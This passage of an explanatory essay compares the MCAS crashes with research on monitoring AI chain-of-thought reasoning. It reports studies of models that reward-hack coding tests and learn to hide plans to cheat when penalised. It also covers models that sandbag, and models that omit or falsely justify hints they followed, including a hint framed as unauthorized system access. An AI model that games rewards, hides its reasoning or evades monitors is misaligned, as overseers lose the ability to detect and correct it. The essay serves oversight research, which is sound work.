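The EAIB named the repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed all concern Boeing's design, testing, training and information. In comments that AeroInside reproduces, the NTSB agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause, but wanted to add the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and failure to manage thrust. It argued that the pilots could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures. The BEA emphasized what the crew failed to do before MCAS first activated. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reported that some people involved in the investigation thought pilot performance had played a greater role than the design.

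None of this evidence comes from wholly disinterested parties. Ethiopia's government owns the airline, and Boeing advised the American team. The investigators also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The Americans and French blamed a bird strike and the Ethiopians blamed an electrical fault, but the pilots faced the same false reading either way.

Much of the argument about information concerns how well pilots need to understand a system to control it. For example, the EAIB complained that no document for flight crews explained that a false angle-of-attack reading could disable the automatic throttle. The NTSB answered that the crew did not need this explanation, because the procedures for a shaking column or an airspeed disagreement already included switching the automatic throttle off. Boeing originally made a similar case for leaving MCAS out of the manual, arguing that a pilot who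 responds correctly to the symptoms does not need to know the cause.

As on the Lion Air flight, the symptoms did not point to a single procedure. Within two minutes, Flight 302's pilots had at least three procedures to consider, for a stall warning, unreliable airspeed and a runaway stabilizer. Nobody can diagnose software from first principles while an aircraft is diving, but knowing that all three problems came from one bad sensor would have helped the pilots decide what to do first.

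After the Lion Air crash, Ethiopian Airlines asked Boeing about MCAS and the order of the checklists. The EAIB said Boeing had refrained from explaining, but the NTSB pointed to a reply dated 3 December 2018, which it said gave specific guidance. The airline did get an answer, but the passage the NTSB quoted repeats the bulletin's instruction to use the cutout switches without specifying how far a pilot should correct the stabilizer before cutting the power.

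The BEA reported that pilots who later flew the scenario in a simulator found it instinctive to keep applying electric trim until the force on the column eased. This only partly supports the criticism of the captain, because those pilots were recreating a known accident. They also acknowledged that such long inputs were unusual, and the EAIB noted that pilots normally press the switch for only two or three seconds.

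Both sides nevertheless accept that the warnings did not prepare this crew. The NTSB wanted to list the airline's failure to prepare its pilots as a contributing factor, while the EAIB wrote that the bulletin and directive did not have the intended effect.

### Information in the moment

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, researchers who study how people work with automation, described a similar problem in airliners in the 1990s. Cockpit automation had become powerful enough to change an aircraft's path on its own, but it gave crews little feedback about what it was doing or would do next. Even experienced pilots could be surprised by systems they had trained on, because they could understand a system in general without knowing which part of it was active at a given moment. Sarter and Woods therefore argued for better feedback as well as better training.

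MCAS fits this description closely, and so does the automatic throttle on flight 302. The throttle stopped working normally without any warning, and the only sign was that a small label on the display still read "ARM" when it should have changed to "N1". The EAIB observed that people notice an alert most easily when something appears, disappears or changes colour, or when a sound accompanies it, but here the crew would have had to notice that a label had not changed.

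Other displays changed but contradicted one another. A red and black band on the captain's airspeed display indicated that the aircraft was dangerously slow, while the number beside it kept rising. The shaking control column reinforced the false warning. US certification rules already required alerts to help crews identify a problem and choose a response, and to remain understandable when several appeared together. But the NTSB found that the FAA's guidance gave manufacturers no clear direction about considering multiple alerts when evaluating how pilots would respond.

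For the MAX, Boeing relied on assumptions about pilots that were consistent with FAA guidance. Four of the assumptions the NTSB listed can be compared with what happened on flight 302.

| Boeing's assumption | Flight 302 |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise an unwanted movement and can counter it with the normal controls | The captain pulled back and trimmed, but left most of the first MCAS movement uncorrected |
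| Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength | The crew pulled with an average force of 94 pounds for about two and a half minutes |
| The pilot immediately trims to relieve heavy controls | The captain's first correction lasted two seconds, after MCAS had moved the stabilizer for nine |
| The crew follows the memorised procedure | The crew cut the power after 38 seconds, then restored it |

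In 2019 the NTSB concluded that manufacturers needed better ways to test such assumptions, and it called for diagnostic tools to make failure indications clearer and help pilots prioritise them. This is compatible with its later criticism of the crew, because a procedure may be capable of saving an aircraft even if many crews will not complete it under those conditions. The designer of a safeguard has to consider both whether the procedure works and whether crews will complete it.

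Flight 302's crew had a general warning about MCAS but no display of its activity. A chain of thought gives an overseer nearly the reverse, a view of the system's activity without a general warning about it. Even a short message that MCAS was moving the stabilizer because of the left sensor would have spared the pilots several minutes of working that out, provided it stood out from the other alerts.

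Even a clear message would have left the crew with poor means of recovery. The cutout switches disabled both MCAS and the pilots' electric trim, so stopping the software also removed the easiest way to undo its effects. The pilots then could not turn the manual trim wheel, and investigators who tried to land a simulator with the stabilizer in that position failed. Restoring power gave the pilots electric trim again but also re-enabled MCAS, which would activate five seconds after they stopped trimming.

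## OpenAI's coding models: reasoning that disclosed cheating

In a study that OpenAI published in March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues had a second AI model read the reasoning of a model that was learning to write code. They found that the first model often wrote down its plans to cheat, so its reasoning gave overseers the kind of display that the pilots of flight 302 lacked. This is the strongest evidence that readable reasoning gives overseers an advantage, though the second half of the study showed how a developer can lose that advantage.

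### Plans to cheat, in plain words

Programming suits reinforcement learning because a computer can score the results. The model submits code and earns a reward if the code passes a set of tests. But a model that can edit files and run commands may find a way to pass or avoid the tests without solving the problem. If this shortcut earns the same reward as a correct solution, training makes the model more likely to use it again. This is called reward hacking, and a developer who looks only at the scores will mistake it for progress.

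The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* reports that OpenAI's researchers thought reading chains of thought could be one of the few tools for controlling superhuman AI systems. They used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that does not write out long reasoning before it answers, to monitor a frontier reasoning model during training. According to The Decoder, the reasoning model often revealed its intentions, either in a phrase such as "Let's hack" or in a clear plan to get around the tests instead of doing the task.

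The researchers compared a monitor that saw only the model's actions with one that also saw its chain of thought. OpenAI reported in its announcement that the monitor with access to the reasoning was far more effective and caught hacks that the other missed. This comparison matters more than the quotations, because reasoning that discloses cheating is of little use to an overseer who could have spotted the cheating in the code.

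Code is often ambiguous about intent. A function that returns a fixed value might be a placeholder, a sensible default or an attempt to fool a test, and a monitor that sees only the function has to guess. A monitor that also reads the model's reasoning has much less to guess if the model has just written that the test checks for only one value. OpenAI expected the gap between the two monitors to widen as agents' actions became more complex. Its example was a bug planted in 10,000 lines of new code, which a reviewer might never find by reading the code but could easily suspect after reading the agent's plan. The stabilizer's movements on Lion Air 610 were similarly ambiguous.

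Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, say that Baker's monitors caught frontier models' coding hacks with high reliability. They contrast this with other researchers' mixed results in detecting sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The difference is a reason not to generalise too quickly from code. A comparison of monitors can also count only the cheating that researchers can confirm, so a hack that nobody noticed would not appear as a failure.

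The conditions favoured the overseers in other ways. OpenAI owned the model and could read everything it wrote. The cheating happened during training, where a late discovery wastes a developer's time and money but does not cause a plane crash. In this half of the study, the model had not yet lost any reward for writing down a plan to cheat.

### Penalising the reasoning

A monitor this good at detecting cheating could also be used in training to discourage it. OpenAI's researchers tried this, penalizing the model whenever the monitor found a plan to cheat. Under the heading "Stopping 'bad thoughts' may not stop bad behavior", OpenAI reported that the model made fewer incriminating statements but kept cheating and learned to hide its intentions.

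The model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about cheating in a way the monitor recognises. Both changes raise its score, and training reinforces whichever raises it more. The second change does not require any intention to deceive. Attempts that happened to cheat without an obvious statement of intent scored higher than attempts that cheated and included one, so training made the first kind more common.

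In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) uses a simple mathematical model, in which penalties act like natural selection, to work out when penalizing cheating leads AI systems to hide it. On tasks that a system is confident it can solve, a penalty for detected cheating can restore honest effort. On tasks where it is not confident, the penalty replaces open cheating with concealed cheating if concealment reduces the system's reward by less than the penalty would and concealed cheating still earns more reward than honest work.

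As an invented example, suppose that a solution that passes the tests earns 10 points and that detected cheating carries a 10-point penalty. The monitor detects 95% of open cheating but only 20% of concealed cheating, and the extra effort of concealment takes away 1 point. Open cheating then earns an average of 10 − 9.5 = 0.5 points, while concealed cheating earns 10 − 2 − 1 = 7. Honest work earns 10 points times the chance of success.

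| Model's chance of solving the task honestly | Honest work | Open cheating | Concealed cheating | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 0.5 | 7 | Honest work |
| 10% | 1 | 0.5 | 7 | Concealed cheating |
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 7 | Concealed cheating |

The penalty worked in the first row and made matters worse in the other two. Without it, the model would have cheated openly on the hard tasks, and the monitor would have caught it 95% of the time. With the penalty, the model still cheats on those tasks but conceals it, and the monitor usually misses it. To deter concealed cheating on the impossible task, the monitor would have to catch more than 90% of it. If concealment took off only a tenth of a point, that threshold would be 99%. Hochberg similarly finds that when cheating and concealment have little downside for the model, deterring concealment on unsolvable tasks requires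 near-certain detection.

Hochberg finds that two other approaches need not encourage concealment. The developer can stop rewarding the cheating, often by repairing the tests so that the shortcut no longer passes. This works whatever the model writes. Or the developer can reward the model for admitting that a task is impossible. In the example above, 8 points for an admission would be more than the 7 for concealed cheating. The developer would then have to check the admissions, because a model with an even chance of solving a task would earn more by declaring it impossible than by trying.

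*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) uses a similar incentive analysis and concludes that more training against an imperfect monitor can make an AI agent less safe, because the agent gets better at evading the monitor. Improving the monitor helps, but Baum argues that the incentive remains. He also argues that training can favour motivated reasoning, in which a model reasons towards a convenient conclusion, even when nobody scores the reasoning itself. If so, leaving the reasoning unpunished would not be enough to keep it candid. The model might write a plausible argument that a rule did not apply, where it would once have admitted to breaking the rule.

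These theoretical results depend on the payoffs, but OpenAI's experiment produced the outcome they predict, and the company has drawn a practical lesson from it. In the post *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang, Baker and other OpenAI researchers (2026) write that the company aims to avoid applying strong optimization pressure directly to chains of thought. It still uses monitors to detect reward hacking in frontier models and misbehaviour by the agents it runs internally.

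This restraint means that a developer may read a plain statement that the model intends to cheat and have to leave it unpunished, even though penalising it would make the training results look better almost at once. The developer can still use what it learns from the statement to repair the task, but it must also make sure that no other part of its training accidentally penalises the same text.

After such a penalty, an overseer who finds nothing suspicious in the reasoning is much like a pilot who trusted the MAX's AOA Disagree alert, which did not work on most of the fleet. An overseer who is unaware that the developer trained the model against the monitor won't know to discount a clean result, and may be worse off than with no chain of thought to read.

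AI systems in use do not yet seem to conceal much misbehavior. Rein (October 2026) observed in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, a post for the evaluation organisation METR, that recent incidents had left significant evidence in reasoning traces and logs.

### A score for monitorability

One study of coding could not show how well monitoring works for other kinds of behaviour, or let developers compare one model with the next. In December 2025 Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a set of 13 evaluations, covering 24 environments, to measure this more systematically. OpenAI divides them into three types according to what the monitor has to work out:

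- **Intervention evaluations** test whether a monitor can tell why behaviour changed. Researchers alter something in the model's input, for example by adding a hint to a question, and check whether the monitor finds signs of the hint's influence.
- **Process evaluations** test whether it can tell how the model reached its answer. They use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematical question that requires one of certain theorems. Human experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to identify the one the model took.
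- **Outcome-property evaluations** test whether it can identify some feature of the result that researchers can check independently, such as whether the model's code cheats.

Baker's study falls into the third group. The other two cover cases in which the final output may look perfectly ordinary.

The evaluations score monitors by g-mean², which is the true positive rate (the share of real cases the monitor flags) multiplied by the true negative rate (the share of harmless cases it clears). A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

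Multiplying the two rates prevents a monitor from scoring well by being strict or lenient about everything. A monitor that flags every run catches all the cheating but clears none of the honest work, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0. Averaging the rates would give it 0.5, the same as a coin flip. Random guessing scores at most 0.25, however often the guesser flags a run.

The score doesn't reflect how common misbehaviour is, which matters to anyone who has to respond to the alarms. Suppose a model cheats in one run out of every thousand and the monitor scoring 0.72 reads 100,000 runs. It will catch 80 of the 100 cheats but also flag 9,990 honest runs, about 125 false alarms for each real one. A second, more careful check could sort through the flagged runs afterwards, but the monitor would be close to useless to someone who had to decide at once whether to stop an agent. Aircraft designers have the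 same problem with cockpit alerts, as the false stall warnings on both MCAS flights showed.

In the outcome-property evaluations, researchers can usually tell whether a given run is a positive. The intervention evaluations are harder to score because a single answer doesn't show whether a hint produced it. Guan's team therefore estimated the hint's effect from many runs. For example, if a model picks a certain answer in 20 of 100 runs without a hint and in 80 of 100 with one, the hint influenced at least 60 of those 80 answers, or 75%. If the monitor finds signs of that influence in 48 of the 80, or 60%, its true positive rate is 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 0.8.

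This calculation may overstate the monitor's sensitivity. The hint may also have influenced some of the 20 answers that the model would have given anyway, which would mean there were more cases to detect and the monitor missed more of them. Bürger and colleagues use the same measure of sensitivity but don't combine it with a true negative rate. They argue that researchers usually cannot establish from such experiments that a hint had no influence on a particular answer, so they have no reliable set of negatives on which to test the monitor. If they are right, g-mean² is better justified for cheating in code than for the influence of hints.

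Small samples can also distort measurements of monitorability. In one training run, Guan's team saw monitorability for sandbagging appear to fall late in training because the model had almost stopped sandbagging, though the drop looked like a sign that the model was learning to hide what it was doing. The team had run each problem 30 times with encouragement to underperform and 30 times without. On many problems the small difference between the two was chance, so the monitor scored poorly for failing to detect sandbagging that had not occurred.

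To correct this, they now split the runs for each problem, using 60% to decide whether the effect is real and the other 40% to calculate the score. Without the split, the chance fluctuation that got a problem into the sample would also inflate its measured effect. They also report no score for an intervention evaluation if fewer than 10% of its problems pass. When they applied these rules to the same training run, the supposed decline disappeared because the later stages no longer had enough genuine cases to measure. A well-behaved model produces fewer such cases, so its monitorability is harder to evaluate.

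### What the 2025 measurements found

In almost every setting OpenAI tried, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. This extended Baker's result beyond coding. Monitorability scores were generally good, but there were exceptions. They were very low on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can recognise reasoning aimed at pleasing the user.

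Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor, which suggested to OpenAI that developers could use more computation to improve oversight. A small model that thinks at length may be about as capable as a large one that thinks briefly, but the small one puts more of its work into text. To test this idea, the researchers trained a family of models whose pre-training computation varied by a factor of about 100. They found that a developer could often replace a large model on a low reasoning setting with a smaller model on a higher one, and gain a good deal of monitorability for a small loss of capability. They call the drawback of this switch, mostly extra computation, a "monitorability tax". The smaller models also take longer to answer. OpenAI trained each size only once, so chance may have affected the comparison.

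After a model had finished, the researchers also asked it follow-up questions, such as whether it had made meaningful use of a hint, and gave the monitor the new reasoning as well as the old. This generally improved monitorability, especially where the model had first reasoned only briefly. The gain was smaller when the monitor saw only the follow-up answers. Even under direct questioning, the models evidently disclosed more in their reasoning than in their answers to the user. A crew cannot question its flight software this way, which may be one of the more useful differences between the two cases for investigators.

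*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) puts the average g-mean² in OpenAI's tests at roughly 0.7 to 0.8. A monitor that caught real cases and cleared innocent ones equally well would score 0.75 if it was right about 87% of the time on each. Such a monitor would be useful as one layer of protection, but it would miss about one real case in eight.

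The average depends heavily on which tests are included. Duzan and Stickland obtained scores of 0.16, 0.18, 0.49 and 0.81 in four sets of their own tests, where an irrelevant detail influenced a model that had not been told to hide it. Their monitor was told exactly which influence to look for, so inexperience does not explain the low scores. The reasoning often contained no sign of the influence.

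Outside researchers could also read less of the reasoning than OpenAI could. OpenAI could compare its own models only with those whose developers made the full chain of thought available: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small version of DeepSeek R1. Duzan and Stickland received only summaries of the reasoning from the Claude 4.5 models in their study.

The models behind OpenAI's figures, including o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 Thinking, are no longer current. At the time, OpenAI examined two large reinforcement learning runs and found no meaningful loss of monitorability, but warned that training on a much greater scale might cause one. Its researchers have since become more pessimistic. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.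 At the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were already weakening. A score of 0.7 to 0.8 for the models of 2025 therefore does not show how well a monitor would perform on those of December 2026.

### How much the reader has to understand

A monitor can fail because the text omits important information or because the monitor doesn't understand what is there. Guan and colleagues therefore treat monitorability as a joint property of the model and its monitor. Their shared knowledge can make up for gaps in the text. If a model skips the step 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication, its written reasoning is incomplete, but a monitor that knows the multiplication table can still follow it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026)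 accordingly treats the monitor's ability to detect dangerous behaviour as a separate requirement, in addition to readable and faithful reasoning.

In Baker's coding experiments, GPT-4o did not need to be able to solve the programming task to understand a stated plan to get around the tests. Reasoning that goes wrong in a less obvious way is much harder to monitor.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with physics. Three frontier models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each attempted 79 difficult problems, writing their solutions in numbered steps. The researchers did not plant any errors. They used judgements from physicists and other AI models to establish whether each solution contained a false step and where the first one occurred. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite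 an error along the way.

Eight AI models then read the solutions without access to the correct answers. The last column of the table is the product of the two rates that Yeadon and colleagues report for each monitor, which equals g-mean².

| Monitor | Flawed solutions flagged | Sound solutions cleared | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97% | 8% | 0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 34% | 74% | 0.25 |
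| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 38% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 54% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K3 (brief reasoning) | 39% | 90% | 0.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 43% | 84% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 82% | 0.63 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 96% | 0.70 |

Two of the monitors did about as well as chance, and only two did well. DeepSeek V4 Flash caught almost every error because it flagged almost everything. On average, the monitors identified the exact step where a flawed solution first went wrong only 26% of the time, partly because the task is hard. In a pilot study, pairs of human annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step.

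The 24 solutions with a right answer and a faulty argument most closely resemble reward hacking, since the result looks fine and only the reasoning is wrong. For solutions with correct answers, Yeadon and colleagues found that the average of the two rates was 0.586, where guessing gives 0.5. Telling the monitors the correct answer raised this only to 0.597. Knowing the answer helped a great deal on solutions with wrong answers, because a monitor could compare the two answers and infer a mistake somewhere. An evaluation that supplies the answers can therefore make a monitor seem better at checking arguments than it is.

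The researchers also took solutions that ended in a wrong answer and told seven of the monitors that the answer was correct. The share of solutions flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when the monitors had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had previously found the exact error without help. When told the answer was correct, it passed the solution in 98 of those cases. The two best monitors were also affected, and Fable 5's flagging rate fell from 83% to 19%.

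When a coding model's reward hack succeeds, the tests pass. A monitor that gives too much weight to the test results may then approve the model's reasoning because of tests that the model cheated to pass. It might be safer to have the monitor judge the reasoning before it sees the results.

Monitors that have to intervene in time face a further difficulty because they cannot wait for the end of the argument. When Yeadon and colleagues revealed the solutions one step at a time, the monitors' average accuracy fell from 0.637 to 0.614, and they found the exact error 20% of the time instead of 26%. The difference is modest, and the researchers caution that the procedure changed several things at once. But one of those changes would also affect a live monitor, which gets another chance to raise a false alarm at each new step. A monitor whose false alarms are tolerable on a finished text may therefore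 interrupt constantly when it reads each step as it appears.

The physics results do not carry over directly to deliberate cheating. Only two of the 24 errors behind correct answers undermined the main argument, and the rest were in side remarks, made no difference or were repaired by the model itself. The models also wrote these solutions for a reader, at the researchers' request, whereas a chain of thought is working text. A plan to cheat may be easier to recognise than a subtle physics mistake, because it concerns what the model intends to do. But a monitor needs to know the subject to judge whether a model's stated justification is sound. OpenAI's tests were consistent with this, as larger and more capable models generally made better monitors. According to the UK AI Security Institute's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it is now typical to have one frontier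 agent monitor another.

None of the physics errors came from a model trying to mislead its reader. In the *Science News* article *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, Brodsky (2026) reported on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. Shiromani and Richter (2026) argue in *A False Average* that when the actions look clean, monitors are most vulnerable to an adversary who controls the reasoning. Baker's monitor also gained most from the chain of thought in those cases, because the code alone would not have revealed the cheating.

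## Hint experiments: reasoning that omits what decided the answer

OpenAI's coding models often wrote down their plans to cheat, so a monitor that read their reasoning caught hacks it would have missed in the code. In hint experiments, researchers add a hint to a question, expecting it to sway the model's answer, and then look for the hint in the model's written reasoning. The reasoning is readable and often sensible, but it usually omits the hint that decided the answer. Researchers disagree about whether reasoning omits the hint only when a task is so easy that the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning.

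### How a hint test works

A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and records the answer, say B. The researcher then picks another option at random, say D, and asks again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model switches to D, a second AI model checks whether the chain of thought mentions the professor. If the model does not switch to D, the researcher discards the case because the hint had no visible effect. Zaman and Srivastava used this version in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025). Others have hidden the hint in formatting or in the order of the answers.

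Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one test, they put several solved questions before the real one and ordered their options so that the right answer was always (A). Models then tended to choose (A) for the real question too, and wrote reasoning that supported it without mentioning the pattern. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, biases of this kind lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points.

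In Turpin's experiment, the researchers compared similar cases in which a biasing feature changed the answer but never appeared in the reasoning, so some of its influence must have reached the answer without passing through the text. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay sceptical of the wider conclusions people draw from this research, describes the experiment as a test of the simplest picture of a chain of thought, in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer.

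Before reasoning models existed, Turpin's team tested models that wrote out steps because they were prompted to. A model trained to reason at length might have been more likely to state what decided its answer.

### Anthropic's study of April 2025

Anthropic repeated the test on two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Some of its hints were fairly neutral, such as the professor's opinion or a block of invented metadata containing the answer. Others were hints an overseer would particularly want to know about. In one, Anthropic told the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the system, gave it the supposedly correct answer and left it to decide whether to use it. The hinted answer was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

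Both models usually left out the hints they used. Claude mentioned them 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For the more worrying group of hints, which included the unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

The chains that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites a more striking failure from research on reasoning models, in which a model wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" and then followed the hint.

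Anthropic's researchers thought that if a model learned to rely more on its chain of thought for hard problems, it might also write down more of what it was using. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems, rewarding only the results. On MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects, disclosure of hints at first rose by 63% in relative terms, then levelled off at 28%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose by 41% and levelled off at 20%.

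Another of Anthropic's experiments more closely resembled the cheating in OpenAI's study. The researchers gave models hints that pointed to wrong answers, such as grading code that revealed which answer would score, and rewarded the models for choosing them. The models learned to exploit the hints in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the scenarios their reasoning mentioned using the hints less than 2% of the time. Often they wrote a false justification instead. In Anthropic's illustration, a model is asked which of four things increases the risk of cancer, sees a hint pointing to fish, and writes a long explanation of why fish is correct.

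An overseer looking for phrases like "Let's hack" would have found almost nothing in these transcripts. The task probably explains much of the difference from OpenAI's results. A model can follow a hint just by choosing a letter, but to pass coding tests without solving the problem, it has to find a weakness in the tests and write code that exploits it.

Anthropic acknowledged that the scenarios were contrived and that it had tested models from only two companies on multiple-choice questions. It also noted that the questions were not hard enough to require a chain of thought, the point defenders of monitoring have emphasized most.

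### Incomplete or untrue

Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test confuses an untrue account with an incomplete one. A chain of thought compresses a computation spread across a whole network into a few paragraphs, so it has to leave things out, and the hint may be one of them.

The researchers ran the test on three small models, and at least 80% of the reasoning chains failed in every setting. But when they replaced the failed chains with three dots, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and up to 60% of the time in one. The written reasoning had evidently contributed to those answers even though it did not mention the hint. In a causal analysis, they also found that part of a hint's influence could pass through text that never mentioned it.

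The two researchers then gave the models more attempts. If a chain leaves out the hint only because it is a selective summary, another attempt might include it. With the professor hint, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts that followed the hint, while the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was in metadata or marked with black squares, extra attempts made little difference. The models may treat a person's recommendation, but not a formatting mark, as worth acknowledging.

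This is a good reason not to dismiss a chain of thought as fiction just because it omits a hint. It is less reassuring to someone monitoring an agent, who has only the chain the agent wrote this time. An investigator can run the same question 16 times, but would first need a reason to suspect the answer.

### When a model needs its reasoning

A more important objection is that the models in hint tests could have answered without writing anything. A language model can detect that a professor favours D in a single pass through its layers, and it may settle on D before it writes a word. The written reasoning would then only support an answer the model already had. On this view, there is little reason to expect the reasoning to mention the professor's preference, and the omission shows only that researchers were reading the wrong kind of text.

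Transformers can do only so many serial steps without writing out intermediate results, so on a hard enough task those results must appear in the chain of thought, where a monitor can read them. In a comment on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a forum post about Anthropic's study, one reader warned against treating the study as strong evidence against monitoring. The reader's hopes for monitoring rested on reasoning "sufficiently difficult and serially deep" that it had to appear in the text. For example, a model might need to work out that its developers would not modify it if it complied during training, and then plan how to act without getting caught, which takes much more thought than noticing a hint.

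Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper that a chain of thought becomes monitorable when the model needs it to reach its answer. METR reported supporting evidence the same year, after giving models clues to questions they could not otherwise feasibly answer. According to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the chain almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to tell that the model had used it. The chain could be informative in this way without being a faithful account of the model's thinking. METR also found that monitors detected complex reasoning more reliably than simple reasoning.

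Anthropic's finding that disclosure was on average lower on harder questions seems to count against this argument, because a model should have depended more on its reasoning there. But a hint that gives away the answer is as easy to follow on a hard question as on an easy one. Duzan and Stickland found the same thing with questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems on which their models scored only 7% to 31% without a hint. They placed the correct answers to the example questions in a telling position, much as Turpin had. For six of the seven models, the monitor detected the influence of this pattern in only 5% of the answers that the pattern changed. The exception was Grok 3 Mini, at 75%.

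How much a model needs its written reasoning also depends on the model. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found that the reasoning begins to drive the answer as a task approaches the limit of the model's competence. On easy tasks, the model can reach its answer without relying on what it writes. A monitor may then flag a written error that had no effect on the answer, or approve reasoning that looks sound but omits a shortcut the model took. More tasks are easy for a stronger model, so a monitor that works well on one model may, on its successor, be reading text that doesn't affect the answer.

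### Needed reasoning that still left things out

A model can need its reasoning to reach an answer without needing it for the particular influence an overseer cares about to affect that answer. Bürger and colleagues built their study around this distinction, which the earlier argument did not make clearly. They define four levels of necessity, each including the requirements of the one before, and illustrate the differences with a hypothetical model that cheats on a coding task.

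| Level | What the model needs its chain of thought for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The task and the cheat are both simple, and the model just writes in the results that the tests expect |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model reasons its way to the conclusion that the task is too hard, then writes in the expected results, which takes no further reasoning |
| 2 | Processing the influence, which cannot act separately from the reasoning | The possibility of cheating affects the reasoning at several points, but no part of the reasoning is devoted to it |
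| 3.m | Processing the influence over at least *m* consecutive passes through the network devoted mainly to it | The cheat is so elaborate that planning it takes *m* passes |

Reasoning might omit an influence on the answer because the model chose its answer before it started writing. That can explain omissions only at Level 0, because from Level 1 upwards the model could not have reached the answer that early. Bürger's team set out to find whether the reasoning still omitted influences at those higher levels.

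The researchers needed tasks that were too hard to answer immediately and had enough options to make lucky guesses unlikely. In one task, a model reads a patient's record and chooses among ten thyroid conditions. The record has 22 attributes, including age, sex, medication and laboratory results. The researchers delete the sentence containing one attribute, run the model many times with and without that sentence, and compare how often it reaches the correct diagnosis.

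Call the rate of correct answers *p*₁₁ when the attribute is in the record and *p*₀₁ when it is missing, with the model reasoning before it answers in both cases. By the same calculation that Guan's team used for hints, the smallest share of the correct answers that the attribute must have influenced is

*R* = (*p*₁₁ − *p*₀₁) / *p*₁₁

Let πZ be the share of those correct answers in which the chain of thought actually uses the attribute to argue for or against a diagnosis. The monitorability score is

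*M* = min(1, πZ / *R*)

In an invented example, a model diagnoses a patient correctly in 600 of 1,000 runs when the record gives the patient's sex, and in 450 of 1,000 when it does not. Then *p*₁₁ = 0.60 and *p*₀₁ = 0.45, so *R* = 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25, which means the patient's sex must have influenced at least 150 of the 600 correct answers. If the reasoning uses the patient's sex in 12 of those 600, πZ = 0.02 and *M* = 0.02 / 0.25 = 0.08. The reasoning then discloses the influence 8 times for every 100 times it must have occurred.

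As with hints, the true number of influenced answers could be higher, so a low *M* understates the problem if anything.

The team also made the model answer without reasoning first, to check that it needed its reasoning. They counted a case as Level 1 only if the probability of the correct diagnosis then fell below 1%. They left out attributes that changed the rate of correct answers by 8 percentage points or less, because such small effects are hard to measure with 1,000 runs and may not be important enough to expect a mention. Models often open by restating the patient's details, so the AI model that judged the reasoning did not count an attribute as disclosed if it was only repeated, as when the reasoning includes "61-year-old male" but never returns to the patient's sex.

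The main results come from Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters. Among correct thyroid diagnoses for which the model needed its reasoning, the patient's sex influenced at least 19%. A field recording whether there was a query about the patient's use of thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence, and both monitorability scores were close to zero. On a second task, with 48 possible diseases, the monitorability scores for the patient's age and sex were also well below 1.

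The researchers ran an ordinary hint test as a check and unexpectedly found that two of the smaller models sometimes gave the hinted answer only when they reasoned first, and did not always disclose the hint. Even in the classic test, then, some reasoning that omits the hint may help produce the answer rather than justify it afterward.

### How the influence got in

A defender of monitoring could accept all this and argue that the model may have needed to write out its reasoning to interpret the laboratory results, and only then adjusted the diagnosis for the patient's sex in a single unwritten step. That would be Level 1, and the written reasoning would still be a reliable record of the difficult part.

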